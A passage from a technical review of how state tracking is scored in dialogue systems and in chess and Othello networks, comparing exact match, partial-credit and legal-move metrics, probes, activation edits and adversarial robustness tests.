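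To check the score against human judgement, Dey and colleagues asked 11 people to mark 100 conversations as satisfactory or not. The correlation with these ratings was 0.37 for flexible goal accuracy and 0.33 for exact match. Both correlations are weak, and with 100 conversations the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

Aksu and Chen try to count each mistake only once. Their metric, granular change accuracy, counts a slot only when its true or predicted value changes, and classifies each change as correct, wrong, missed or added. They use these counts to compute precision and recall twice, once for whether the tracker filled the right slots and once for whether it gave them the right values. The final score is a weighted harmonic mean of the four figures. If no filled slot has a wrong value, the two versions of precision and recall are equal, and the score is the F-measure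 over changes.

In the conversation about the hotel and the church, the tracker made five correct changes, missed two and added one. Its precision is 5/6 and its recall 5/7, which gives 77%. The other scores for the same conversation follow from their definitions:

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 33% |
| Flexible goal accuracy ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 46% |
| Relative slot accuracy | 61% |
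| Average goal accuracy | 76% |
| Granular change accuracy | 77% |
| Slot accuracy | 94% |

The relative score would be 77% as well, were it not for the rule that gives the correctly empty first turn a zero.

Counting each change once makes the score much less sensitive to the timing of errors, as intended, but the score no longer measures how long the record was wrong. A tracker with a wrong destination throughout the conversation gets the same 52.4% as one that makes a mistake only at the very end. Aksu and Chen also chose the weights by judgement, giving values nine times the weight of slots because they believe values should count for more. To support the score, they show that it correlates less with the position and spread of mistakes than flexible goal accuracy does. This confirms that the score works as designed, but not that users would prefer the trackers it ranks highest. Aksu and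 Chen also note that it gives no credit for a value that is almost right.

### The case for the strict score

The main argument for exact match is that programs act on the state. A booking system passes the values in the state to the hotel or railway, so one wrong value makes the whole booking wrong. If the tracker gets both stations right but the day wrong, the passenger still ends up with the wrong ticket.

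*PyTOD* (Coca, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for a car-rental service its tracker had not seen in training, searches for available cars succeeded 90% of the time but reservations only 26%. Across the services the paper analysed, the most common error was wrongly copying a value, or failing to copy it, from one task to the next.

They also argue that exact match is often too lenient. Many trackers work out the whole state afresh at every turn, so they may get an early value wrong and later recover it. In a recorded conversation the recovery earns full credit for the later turns. In a live one, the system would already have acted on the wrong value, and the conversation would have gone differently. Coca and colleagues therefore propose a stricter version that counts a state only if it and all earlier states in the same task are right. With $e_m = 1$ for an exactly correct state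 and 0 otherwise, and $m$ running from the start of the task to state $n$:

$$\text{consistent exact match} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\prod_{m \le n} e_m$$

This measure is a compromise between exact match and trajectory exact match because correct states before the first error still count. In the knight example, the two networks that err after the first move would each score 17%, and the one that errs at the end would score 83%.

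| Tracker | Parameters | Exact match | Consistent exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3ST | 220 million | 71.2% | 62.2% |
| SDT-Seq | 220 million | 77.5% | 68.7% |
| PyTOD | 220 million | 76.8% | 72.7% |
| D3ST | 780 million | 76.5% | 67.7% |
| SDT-Seq | 780 million | 82.7% | 74.2% |
| PyTOD | 780 million | 82.2% | 78.4% |

The stricter score turns a slight lead for SDT-Seq into a clear lead for PyTOD, the researchers' own system. PyTOD builds each state on its earlier predictions, so it has fewer lucky recoveries to lose. This advantage doesn't make the objection to recoveries wrong.

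The complaints that exact match is too harsh and that it is too lenient both arise because the user in a recorded conversation can't react to the tracker's mistakes. A live user might notice a wrong date and correct it, in which case the recorded test makes the error last too long. If the user doesn't notice, a later recovery comes too late. Only tests with live or simulated users could show which happens more often.

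However, the booking argument supports only component exact match on the service in use, which is close to what the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset measures. To book a train correctly, a system needs every field of the train booking to be right, but not the price range of a restaurant discussed ten minutes earlier. Dey and colleagues likewise suggest that train and taxi bookings may call for strict scoring, while a user looking for a restaurant or an attraction may tolerate some errors.

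Strict scoring also requires a reliable reference. When Coca and colleagues examined 173 errors of their best tracker, they attributed 45 (26%) to the annotation. A wrong reference entry can cause every later state to be marked wrong, just as a tracker's own mistake can. Chess-World-Model avoids this problem because its true positions come from chess software. People wrote the reference states in MultiWOZ, and researchers have since released four corrected versions of the dataset.

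## Are some errors in a state harmless?

Label accuracy and exact match weight all labels equally, although some mistakes matter far more than others. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) give the example of a predicted chess position that lacks a king but is otherwise correct. It has 63 of 64 squares right (98.4%), but it is useless for continuing the game because the rules of check and checkmate depend on the king. A wrong fullmove number is also one wrong label and also makes exact match zero, but it has no effect on play.

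Edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one written position into another, has the same weakness. In FEN notation, removing the king changes one character. A researcher could give important labels more weight, but the right weights would vary by position, since a pawn may be irrelevant in one game and about to become a queen in another. Harang and colleagues instead compare two positions by the moves they allow, which requires only the rules of the game.

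### Comparing positions by their legal moves

The simplest such score is legal-move match, which checks whether the predicted position allows exactly the same next moves as the true one. Harang and colleagues look further ahead and give partial credit. For a chosen depth of $m$ single turns, their method works as follows:

1. Start from the predicted position, play a random legal move, and repeat until there are $m$ moves.
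2. Check whether the same moves would also be legal from the true position.
3. Repeat this many times. The share of sequences that pass is the precision, $p_m$.
4. Swap the two positions to get the recall, $r_m$.

With $S$ for the true state and $\tilde{S}$ for the predicted one:

$$p_m = P(\text{legal from } S \mid \text{sampled from } \tilde{S}) \qquad\qquad r_m = P(\text{legal from } \tilde{S} \mid \text{sampled from } S)$$

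Precision is low when the predicted position allows moves that are illegal in the true position, and recall is low when it rules out moves that are legal there.

Suppose again that White has opened by moving a knight from g1 to f3, and it is Black's turn. Each prediction in the table has one wrong label out of 75, so its label accuracy is 98.7% and its exact match is zero. The other scores come from counting the legal moves.

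| Wrong label | $p_1$ | $r_1$ | $p_2$ | $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fullmove number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| White's kingside castling right missing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| White king missing | 100% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Bishop on f3 instead of a knight | 100% | 100% | 74% | 77% |
| White to move instead of Black | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The bishop doesn't affect Black's next move. After that, White has 22 legal moves in the true position. The 17 that don't involve the piece on f3 are also legal in the predicted position, so recall is 17/22, or 77%.

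The board with the missing king scores surprisingly high. White's king has no legal moves yet, so removing it only adds two moves, both by other pieces onto the empty square. These figures assume that the chess software accepts a board without a king and ignores check. If it rejects the board, both scores are zero. The method therefore needs a separate validity test to detect the error that motivated it.

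### Why the score falls with depth

A sequence passes only if every move in it is legal in both positions. If a share $p$ of the moves is legal in both at each step, then:

$$p_m = p^m$$

With $p$ at 90%, precision is 66% at depth 4 and 12% at depth 20. If $p$ varies from step to step but never exceeds some value $M$ below 1, the precision at depth $m$, $p_m$, is at most $M^m$, so it still falls exponentially. Scores at different depths are therefore not comparable.

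The decline can also stop. If Black captures the piece on f3, which is a knight in one position and a bishop in the other, the two positions allow the same moves from then on.

Measuring a low score takes many samples. With $N$ sampled sequences and a small $p_m$, the standard error is about $\sqrt{p_m/N}$, so it takes about $1/p_m$ sequences just to make the standard error as small as the score. If half of the moves pass at each step, that is about a million sequences at depth 20.

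Harang and colleagues reduce this number by estimating one step at a time. Let $v_i$ be the share of moves at step $i$ that are legal in the other position, counting only sequences that have passed every earlier step. The precision is then the product of these shares:

$$p_m = \prod_{i=1}^{m} v_i$$

Their program keeps a list of the sequences that have passed so far. It extends each one by every legal move and deletes the extensions that are illegal in the other position. When the list grows beyond $N$ sequences, the program keeps a random sample of $N$ and adjusts their weights. It does no further work on sequences that have already failed. Each share $v_i$ is also much larger than $p_m$, so estimating it takes fewer samples.

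By their calculation, the number of sequences needed grows with the square of the depth, not exponentially. In the example with half of the moves passing, about 400 sequences would replace the million, even if the errors from all 20 steps added up. Harang and colleagues compared the two methods on a pair of positions from random play, with $N$ set to 500. The direct estimates became much noisier with depth, while the stepwise ones stayed far more stable.

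Even with better sampling, both methods choose moves at random, so an error that matters only in purposeful play hardly lowers the score. In the table's position, White must move a pawn and then the bishop before castling, so the missing castling right can't show up before depth 6. At that depth, only about one random sequence in a thousand includes castling, though human players castle early in many games.

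### Legal continuations and edit distance for GPT-4o

Harang and colleagues tried their score on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They took 10,000 human games from Lichess and cut them to five lengths between 5 and 50 moves, with 2,000 games at each length. The model had to turn each list of moves into a position in FEN notation. They scored its answers by precision at depth 4 and by edit distance.

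Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, is the share of pairs of answers that the two scores put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Across all games it was 0.69, so the scores agreed on about 85% of pairs if there were no ties. Within the groups, the correlation fell almost to zero as the games got longer.

The scores probably agree less on positions of similar difficulty than the overall figure suggests. Longer games lead to worse answers on both scores, so pooling short and long games produces agreement even if the scores rank the answers within each group quite differently.

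The low correlation in longer games is harder to interpret. Average precision dropped from about 0.6 in the shortest games to 0.015 in the longest. If the same share of moves passed at each of the four steps, that share would be about 88% in the shortest games and 35% in the longest. The low correlation could mean that the two scores capture different kinds of error, as Harang and colleagues intended. It could also mean that most answers for long games score so close to zero that their order is largely noise, in which case a smaller depth would separate them better. Either way, a correlation with edit distance can't show which score better measures whether a position is usable.

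Harang and colleagues also give a chance baseline from random boards, on which a move was legal only about 0.08% of the time after five moves of play. GPT-4o scored far above this baseline, but in such short games, always answering with the starting position would probably score far above it too.

### Wrong Othello boards with the right moves

In Othello, networks often predict a wrong board that still allows the right moves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained networks to predict the next move, then fine-tuned them to output the whole board. They measured how often the predicted board matched the true one and how often it allowed exactly the same legal moves. The Mamba networks struggled to recover full boards, but their wrong boards often had the same legal moves as the true ones.

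The rules of Othello make it fairly easy for a board with a wrong disc to have the same legal moves as the correct board. A move is legal if it traps discs along at least one line, so if it does so along two, a wrong disc on one of them doesn't make the move illegal. Some of the matches in legal moves would therefore occur even if the errors were random.

Vafa and colleagues tested more directly whether the networks group boards by their legal moves. They randomly labelled each board 0 or 1 and fine-tuned a network on 100 move sequences, each with the label of the board it leads to. They repeated this 100 times with new labels and compared the network's answers on other sequences. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two sequences that lead to the same board, but its answers for different boards should be unrelated. A network that relies on the legal moves will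 also tend to give the same answer for different boards that allow the same moves.

The table shows how well the networks distinguished different boards, from 0 (no better than an uninformative model) to 1 (perfect). RNNs and LSTMs are older recurrent designs, while Mamba and Mamba-2 are predecessors of Mamba-3.

| Network | Different boards, same legal moves | Different boards, different legal moves |
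|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

All five networks were worse at separating boards with the same legal moves, which supports the idea that they group boards by legal moves. But such boards are probably also alike in other ways. The test used openings of up to ten moves, and two boards with the same legal moves are more likely to come from the same stage of the game. A network that grouped boards by general similarity could also be worse at separating them.

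Training on moves could be expected to produce this effect. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) divides the squares of a board into those that affect the next legal moves and those that don't. Next-move prediction directly rewards a network only for representing the first group. The network can still learn about the other squares, because information about them may help it predict later moves. It also uses the same parameters at every turn, so what it learns when a square affects the next legal moves carries over to turns when that square doesn't.

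Rofin and colleagues trained a Transformer on random Othello games and estimated how much each of these sources contributed to the model's representation of the squares. The table gives the 95% confidence intervals for these estimates, in arbitrary units.

| Source | Squares that affect the next moves | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next move | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
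| Predicting later moves | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared parameters | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The network learns about squares that don't affect the next move, mainly through shared parameters, but it learns clearly less about them than about squares that do. A board decoded from such a network should therefore contain more errors on squares that don't matter yet.

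### The same moves now, different moves later

A square that has no effect on the next move may still affect a later one. This is easy to see in a much simpler world that Vafa and colleagues also use. A walker stands on one of five positions in a row and can step left, step right or stay, but can't go past either end. Positions 2 and 3 allow the same three moves, but the walker can take two steps left only from position 3. A model that confuses the two positions gets a perfect legal-move match but may still predict an impossible step one move later.

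Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, provide the formal version. Let $L(q)$ be the set of all move sequences, of any length, that are legal from state $q$. Two states are equivalent if these sets are identical:

$$q_1 \equiv q_2 \iff L(q_1) = L(q_2)$$

Equivalence requires agreement on sequences of every length. Legal-move match compares only sequences of length one, and Harang and colleagues' score samples sequences of length $m$.

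The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, concerns descriptions of a world that contain no redundant states. In such a description, for any two different states, at least one sequence of moves is legal from one but not from the other. Every error in the state can therefore lead to a wrong judgement about some future move, so requiring a state to be equivalent to the true one over all futures amounts to requiring an exact match.

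The 75 chess labels are not such a minimal description, because they include the fullmove number. But Walker and Lyons did avoid another redundancy in standard FEN, which records an en passant square after every two-square pawn advance, even when no enemy pawn can make the capture. Their labels record the square only when the capture is legal, so a network can't fail exact match over a square that makes no difference.

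The shortest sequence that reveals an error can be long. In an example by Vafa, Chen and colleagues, two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full, so the state is the number of discs in each column. They show two different boards that allow the same next moves and that no sequence shorter than four moves can separate. A four-move sequence that separates them must drop all four discs into the same column. If only one column reveals the difference, four random moves from a board with all columns open would reveal it about once in 2,400 tries ($7^4$). About $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ sequences of 29 moves fail to separate the two boards.

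With 1,000 rows, a program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, even though it keeps no record of the board. If a model predicted exactly the right set of next moves after every possible sequence, it would also be right about all longer sequences of moves. But a model that scores close to 100% may still be far from tracking the state.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues therefore test models on the shortest sequences that separate two states, so that the many continuations the states share can't raise the score. They trained Transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, where the state is the current intersection and the destination. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks.

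| Measure | Shortest routes | Altered shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely next turn is legal | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Same continuations after two routes to the same state | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Separating sequences recognised | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
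| Valid routes, 10% chance of a detour at each turn | 8% | 3% | 100% |

The first two networks almost always chose a legal turn and usually found a valid route. But when the researchers replaced some of those turns with other legal ones, nearly all the routes failed. For the network trained on shortest routes, even a 1% chance of a detour at each turn cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%.

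These results don't prove that the two networks represented the wrong intersection. The test treats a turn as rejected if the network gives it a probability of 1% or less. A network trained only on efficient routes may give a legal turn a low probability because the turn leads the wrong way, even if the network represents the taxi's location correctly. This is less of a concern for the network trained on random walks. That network still allowed different continuations after half of the pairs of routes that led to the same state, yet it handled the 10% detours without error.

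Results for Othello also depend on the training games. The original Othello-GPT trained on random legal games did well on these tests and still produced near-perfect games after detours, but the version trained on championship games failed immediately.

### Tasks that need more than the legal moves

Even equivalence over all futures may be too weak, because it considers only which moves are legal. Checkmate and stalemate both leave a player without a legal move, but checkmate is a loss and stalemate is a draw. Similarly, a full Othello board allows no moves, so all full boards are equivalent by this definition, whoever won. To detect when a model confuses such states, a test must also compare whatever else the task depends on, such as the result of the game.

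In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the Othello networks on three questions that require the colours of the discs: whether there are more black or white discs, whether Black has more discs in the top or the bottom half, and how Black's discs are balanced along the edge. The Transformer trained on moves was right 95.6%, 96.5% and 99.6% of the time on the three questions, compared with 75.4%, 85.5% and 96.7% for one that started from random weights. Training on moves therefore gave the Transformer much useful information beyond which moves are legal next. But it still got the majority colour wrong in 4.4% of cases, and the RNN trained on moves got it wrong in 20.8%.

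Vafa and colleagues also report that networks with a stronger tendency to rely on the board did better on these questions. They measure that tendency with a ratio that rises when a network treats sequences leading to the same board alike and separates those leading to different boards. They published the correlations between this ratio and accuracy without signs, as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96. Recalculating them from the published scores of all ten networks, trained and untrained, gives the same sizes but negative signs, so networks with higher ratios tended to do worse. These correlations don't support the claim, though counting the black discs still requires knowing which discs are black.

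Legal continuations are even less informative when almost anything is allowed next. Harang and colleagues suggest extending their method to dialogue tracking, but the user of a booking service can make nearly any request at any time. If the record has the wrong travel day, the user can still make the same requests next, so a score based on allowed requests would count the error as harmless.

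## Does a correct readout show that the model holds and uses the state?

If a readout returns all 75 chess labels correctly for every test position, label accuracy and exact match are both 100%. But we still don't know whether the network or the readout worked out the state, whether the state affects anything else the network does, or whether the readout would stay correct in other kinds of game.

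### What each readout leaves open

A perfect score with the trained heads of Chess-World-Model would only show that a network can learn the state from the true positions, not that it would develop the state by learning to predict moves, as Othello-GPT did. Walker and Lyons warn that people could mistake strong results on their benchmark for a general ability to model the world, even though chess has no hidden information, chance or noise.

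A probe is trained on the true states, even if the network was not, so the probe may be computing part of the state itself. A common control is to train the same probe on an untrained network, whose random weights still pass on some information about the moves. For Othello, Li, Hopkins and colleagues found that non-linear probes got at least 25.4% of squares wrong on an untrained network, compared with 1.7% at the best layer of the trained one. With linear probes, training the network reduced the error much less, from 26.7% to 20.4%.

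The non-linear probe therefore can't compute the board from randomly mixed moves. But the trained network's activations could contain intermediate results, and the probe may finish the computation from those.

A written answer can be wrong even if the model has the right state. In FEN notation, a digit stands for a run of empty squares, so a model that writes 4 instead of 3 produces a row of nine squares and an invalid position. Asking for the same position in another format would help separate notation errors from tracking errors. A correct answer doesn't show that the model was holding the state, because it may work out the state only when asked, as the language models in the box task seem to do.

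In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) define a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state, and they say recent work has converged on this definition. By that definition, 100% exact match from a valid probe would be enough to show that the network has a world model. Testing whether the network uses the state takes a different kind of experiment.

### Editing the decoded board

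Li, Hopkins and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2022. They stopped Othello-GPT partway through its computation, chose one square, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe returned a different colour for that square. Later layers partly restored the original colour, so the researchers repeated the edit at each layer up to the last. If the network uses the decoded board, its predicted moves should fit the edited board instead of the real one.

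The test used 1,000 boards that can arise in legal play and 1,000 that can't, so the network could not have memorised the right moves for the second group.

Nanda and colleagues simplified the edit in 2023. Their linear probe gives a direction in the activations for "mine", "yours" and "empty" on each square, so they only had to add the direction for the new value. They also tried erasing a disc. The table shows the average number of mistakes, counting both legal moves the model missed and illegal moves it predicted.

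| Edit | Mistakes without the edit | Mistakes with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Hopkins and colleagues, reachable boards | 2.23 | 0.22 |
| Li, Hopkins and colleagues, unreachable boards | 1.76 | 0.18 |
| Nanda and colleagues, colour changed | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, disc erased | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Nanda and colleagues, second half of the game | 1.99 | 0.11 |

The two studies use different rules for which moves count as predicted, so their rows aren't directly comparable. But the edits removed most of the mistakes in every row. An average of 0.10 mistakes per case means that the network predicted exactly the right set of moves in at least 90% of cases.

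Chawla and colleagues repeated these edits on networks trained on two Othello-like games at once. A probe trained on one game's boards could steer moves in the other game nearly as well as a probe trained on that second game. Like Nanda and colleagues, they edited all eight layers together, and they caution that this may be a stronger intervention than necessary. The edits show that these directions can control the moves, but not how strongly the network relies on them in normal use.

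Each edit also changed only one square. To respond correctly, the network has to combine that square with others, since the legality of a move in Othello depends on a whole line of discs. But a low average error doesn't show that the network uses all 64 squares, because an average over edits can hide failures on a few squares, just as label accuracy can. Suppose a network ignored two squares and used the other 62 perfectly. Edits to the two ignored squares would fail, with about 2.7 mistakes each. If the tests covered all squares equally, the average would be about 0.08 mistakes ($2.7 \times 2/64$), which is below the 0.10 that Nanda and colleagues measured.

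The network may not always need the whole board to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the probe gets all 64 squares right with the earliest at which the predicted moves are all correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end.

The strict requirement to get all 64 squares right could explain part of the delay, but the pattern remained when they checked only the squares that make the legal moves possible. They suggest that the network may use simpler rules late in the game, when few squares are empty and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move. Since edits to the board still changed its moves at this stage, the network may use both these rules and the board.

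Othello-GPT also follows the rules less reliably late in the game. *From States to Dynamics* (November 2026) measures the probability that the network assigns to illegal moves over 1,000 games. This probability is low at first but reaches 7.1% at move 58. Nanda and colleagues' probes also become less accurate late in the game. But the 2026 study doesn't count fully correct boards or edit the activations, so it can't show whether wrong boards cause the illegal moves.

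### Removing the decoded board

In November 2025, Singh and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT's activations contain a second copy of the board. They trained a linear probe for each square on activations near the end of the network, and these probes got 99.4% of squares right. They then removed the two directions that separate the three values in each probe and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes got only 33% right, the same as random guessing. They concluded that the network represents the board in only one way.

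The result supports the narrower claim that this layer has no second copy that a linear probe can read. A non-linear probe might still find one. The 33% is also suspiciously low, because always answering "empty" would get about half of the squares right. Perhaps the new probes lacked a constant term, so they could not favour one answer regardless of the activations.

The experiment also doesn't test whether the network uses the state, because Singh and colleagues retrained the probes but did not report which moves the network predicts after the directions are removed.

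They did check the moves in another experiment, which switched off individual neurons. For each neuron, they fitted a small decision tree, a set of yes-or-no rules that predicts from the board when the neuron is active. For each playable square, they then chose two patterns of three squares that each make a move there legal, one diagonal and one in a row or column. They switched off the neurons that respond to one of the patterns and looked at positions where only one of the two was present.

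Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases where the targeted pattern made the move legal, and in 8% of cases where the other pattern did. The neurons therefore influence the moves that their rules describe. But in about two thirds of the targeted cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the network must also support it.

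### Correct boards and illegal moves in chess

A network that tracks the board correctly and uses that information properly should rarely make an illegal move. In February 2026, Balogh and Jelasity published a test of this with 24 chess networks of 86 million parameters each. On ordinary games, the best networks, which were trained on the larger sets of 8 to 16 million games, choose a legal move 99.75% to 99.98% of the time.

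Balogh and Jelasity then had an opponent play White and try to make the network fail. The opponent made only legal moves, and the network replied with the move to which it gave the highest probability. In the strongest attack, the opponent picked, from all its legal moves, the one after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. An attack succeeded if the network made an illegal move or wrongly predicted that the game was over. Each network played 1,000 games that began with openings from its own training data.

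Balogh and Jelasity trained a linear board probe together with the network for half of their networks and afterwards for the other half. The table compares the two methods for networks trained to predict the next move. The strongest-attack figures for Lichess are calculated from the differences the paper reports.

| Training games | Board probe | Squares right | Legal moves, ordinary games | Failures against random moves | Failures against strongest attack |
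|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million random | Trained afterwards | 95.54% | 99.86% | 67.3% | 97.2% |
| 10 million random | Trained together | 100.00% | 99.85% | 69.9% | 97.6% |
| 16 million from Lichess | Trained afterwards | 96.98% | 99.85% | 10.7% | about 39% |
| 16 million from Lichess | Trained together | 100.00% | 99.83% | 7.5% | about 35% |

Training the probe and the network together made the decoded boards almost perfect on ordinary games. Per-square accuracy rounded to 100.00%, so it was at least 99.995%, and by the bounds on exact match, at least 99.7% of these boards were entirely right. But the share of legal moves did not rise, and the attacks succeeded almost as often as before.

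The opponent searches for weaknesses, so the failure rates don't estimate how often the networks go wrong in ordinary play. The rates also include wrongly predicted endings, which made up about half of the strongest attack's successes against the network trained on 10 million random games without the joint probe.

Three further results suggest that the move predictions depend little on the decoded board:

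- An attack that chose White's moves to confuse the board probe was usually weaker than random moves. It succeeded in 54.1% of games against the network in the first row, compared with 67.3% for random moves.
- When this attack did lead to an illegal move, the decoded board usually ruled that move out. For the Lichess network with the joint probe, only 2.3% of the illegal moves would have been legal on the decoded board.
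- Balogh and Jelasity calculated which small changes to the final activations would most improve the board readout and which would most improve the move prediction. The two directions were almost perpendicular in all 24 networks, so a small step that improves one has little effect on the other.

They concluded that the decoded boards play no causal role in most of the networks. But all their probes read the last layer, where the board may be a leftover from earlier layers that used it to choose a move. They also didn't edit the board and observe the moves, which the Othello studies did. Their results are strong evidence that a perfect board in the last layer doesn't ensure legal moves, but weaker evidence that the networks never use a board.

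A model can also make an illegal move when its board is correct but it misapplies the rules. Balogh and Jelasity sorted the failures by type. Moving a piece from an empty square or moving an enemy piece clearly points to a wrong board. Two other types were always among the most common: moving a piece that can't legally move, for example because moving it wouldn't stop a check, and a mixed group that includes jumping over pieces and moving the king next to the enemy king. These errors could come from either a wrong board or misapplied rules.

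The networks trained on Lichess games were much harder to attack than those trained on random games, but only in familiar positions. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the test after openings of random legal moves that were not in the training data. The table gives the share of games in which the network failed.

| Random turns in the opening | Strongest attack, probe trained afterwards | Strongest attack, trained together | Random moves, probe trained afterwards | Random moves, trained together |
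|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 39% | about 35% | 10.7% | 7.5% |
| 20 | 66.7% | 65.9% | 24.4% | 22.1% |
| 40 | 78.5% | 73.5% | 36.0% | 27.2% |
| 60 | 86.4% | 79.7% | 49.5% | 34.3% |

Balogh and Jelasity describe the effect of joint training as negligible, but these figures suggest that it may help in unfamiliar positions. After 60 random turns, the network with the joint probe failed against random moves in 34.3% of games, 15 percentage points less than the other network. The comparison covers only one pair of networks, so the difference could be due to chance in training, but it is too large to be due to chance in the selection of the 1,000 games.

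### From human games to random games

Chess-World-Model trains its networks only on human games, so it can test directly whether a network that tracks familiar kinds of games also tracks unfamiliar ones. The table compares the largest network of each family on new human games and on random games cut to the same lengths.

| Network | Positions, human | Positions, random | Whole games, human | Whole games, random |
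|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96% | 97.38% | 99.61% | 76.62% |
| SLiCE | 99.95% | 96.60% | 98.97% | 73.59% |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99% | 99.03% | 99.76% | 89.38% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96% | 98.71% | 99.60% | 82.07% |

On human games, the share of positions with an error is between 0.01% and 0.05%. On random games it is between 1.0% and 3.4%, roughly 30 to 100 times higher. Label accuracy barely changes; the Transformer's, for example, falls from 100.00% to 99.96%.

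The near-perfect scores on human games could come partly from memory, since many chess games begin alike. Walker and Lyons therefore compared the test games with more than 680 million training positions. Only 5 of the 10,000 human test games appeared in full in the training data, but 17.2% of the test positions followed a sequence of moves from a training game, and 22.5% had a board and rule labels that occurred in training.

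Leaving out either group hardly changed the results. The four networks still got 99.93% to 99.98% of the remaining positions exactly right. Leaving out the familiar positions is the stricter check because it also removes every familiar sequence, since any sequence that occurs in training leads to a position that occurs there too. So the networks were not just recalling stored positions, but they could still have relied on patterns that are common in human games, because a new position may differ from a familiar one by a single pawn.

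The move from e1 to g1 shows how such a shortcut could work. In human games, this is usually White castling, so the rook on h1 also moves to f1. But if the piece on e1 is a queen, no rook moves. A network that treated every move from e1 to g1 as castling would nearly always be right in human games and fail more often in random ones. Walker and Lyons did not test for this shortcut, though they suggest targeted tests of castling, en passant and promotion.

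The gap between human and random games shows that none of these networks applies the rules equally reliably in all legal games. But the networks must have learned updates that work far beyond familiar play, because stored human positions could not account for 97% to 99% exact match on random games. They may have learned the right rules for common situations and had too little practice with rare ones.

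Larger networks also make fewer errors. The second-largest networks get between 92.5% and 98.1% of the random positions right, compared with 96.6% to 99.0% for the largest, while the human scores change by only about a tenth of a point. A gap at one size is therefore poor evidence that a design can't learn the rules.

The comparison covers only one kind of unfamiliar game. A network that did equally well on random games might still fail against an opponent who looked for its weaknesses, as happened to the chess networks of Balogh and Jelasity. The confidence intervals account for variation from the choice of test games but not between training runs, so small differences between the networks may not recur.

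### The evidence each claim needs

To show that labels are decodable, researchers need controls on the readout as well as high label accuracy. The same kind of probe should do much worse on an untrained network, and on the trained network it should beat simple rules that don't track the state. If researchers also claim that the network developed the state without being taught it, they must not have used the true state as a training target. This rules out the heads in Chess-World-Model and the jointly trained probes of Balogh and Jelasity as evidence for that claim. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore treat "emergent" and "causal" as separate properties of a world model.

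To claim that the whole state is decodable, researchers need a high exact-match score, with the same controls applied to complete states. They also need tests on unfamiliar states, unless they limit the claim to the kind of game they tested.

Neither exact match nor partial credit is evidence that the network uses the state. To show that, researchers need to edit the network's activations, as in the Othello-GPT experiments. To test whether the network uses the whole board, they could replace the decoded board with one from another game, then check the predicted moves over several turns and report how often every predicted move fits the new board. They could also edit each square separately to find any that don't affect the predictions.

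The other chess labels need their own edits. Removing a castling right should make that kind of castling illegal and leave all other legal moves unchanged. A test based on legal moves can't work for the fullmove number, because no legal move depends on it.

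## Which score better compares models and tracks their progress?

Researchers also use these scores to compare models and to follow one design as it grows or trains. The two scores respond very differently to improvement. If all 75 labels of a chess position are equally accurate and their errors are independent, exact match is label accuracy raised to the 75th power:

| Label accuracy | Exact match |
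|---|---|
| 95% | 2% |
| 98% | 22% |
| 99% | 47% |
| 99.5% | 69% |
| 99.9% | 93% |

Raising label accuracy by 0.1 points adds about 0.2 points of exact match when label accuracy is 95%, but 3.7 points when it is 99%. A network whose label accuracy improves steadily can therefore seem to fail at whole positions for a long time and then learn them quickly.

The four sizes of Transformer that Walker and Lyons tested are an example of this. The middle columns give the results on human test games, and the last column uses the more precise figures for the validation games.

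| Parameters | Label accuracy | Exact match | Wrong labels per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 million | 95.83% | 26.69% | 41,427 |
| 7.8 million | 99.45% | 74.44% | 5,284 |
| 18.1 million | 100.00% | 99.86% | 18 |
| 36.7 million | 100.00% | 99.96% | 3 |

Label accuracy rises by less than 4 points from the smallest network to the next, while exact match rises by almost 48. If errors were independent, exact match would equal label accuracy raised to the power of the number of labels, and it would have risen even more, from 4% to 66%. The power therefore explains the difference well enough.

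It can't explain the next step, from 7.8 to 18.1 million parameters, where the number of wrong labels falls by a factor of about 290, compared with about 8 for the step before and 6 for the step after. The loss, which is the average penalty per label and involves no threshold between right and wrong, falls by almost the same factor. So the labels themselves improved abruptly here, but the improvement is hard to see in label accuracy because 99.45% and 100.00% look so close.

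### The argument that the score creates the jump

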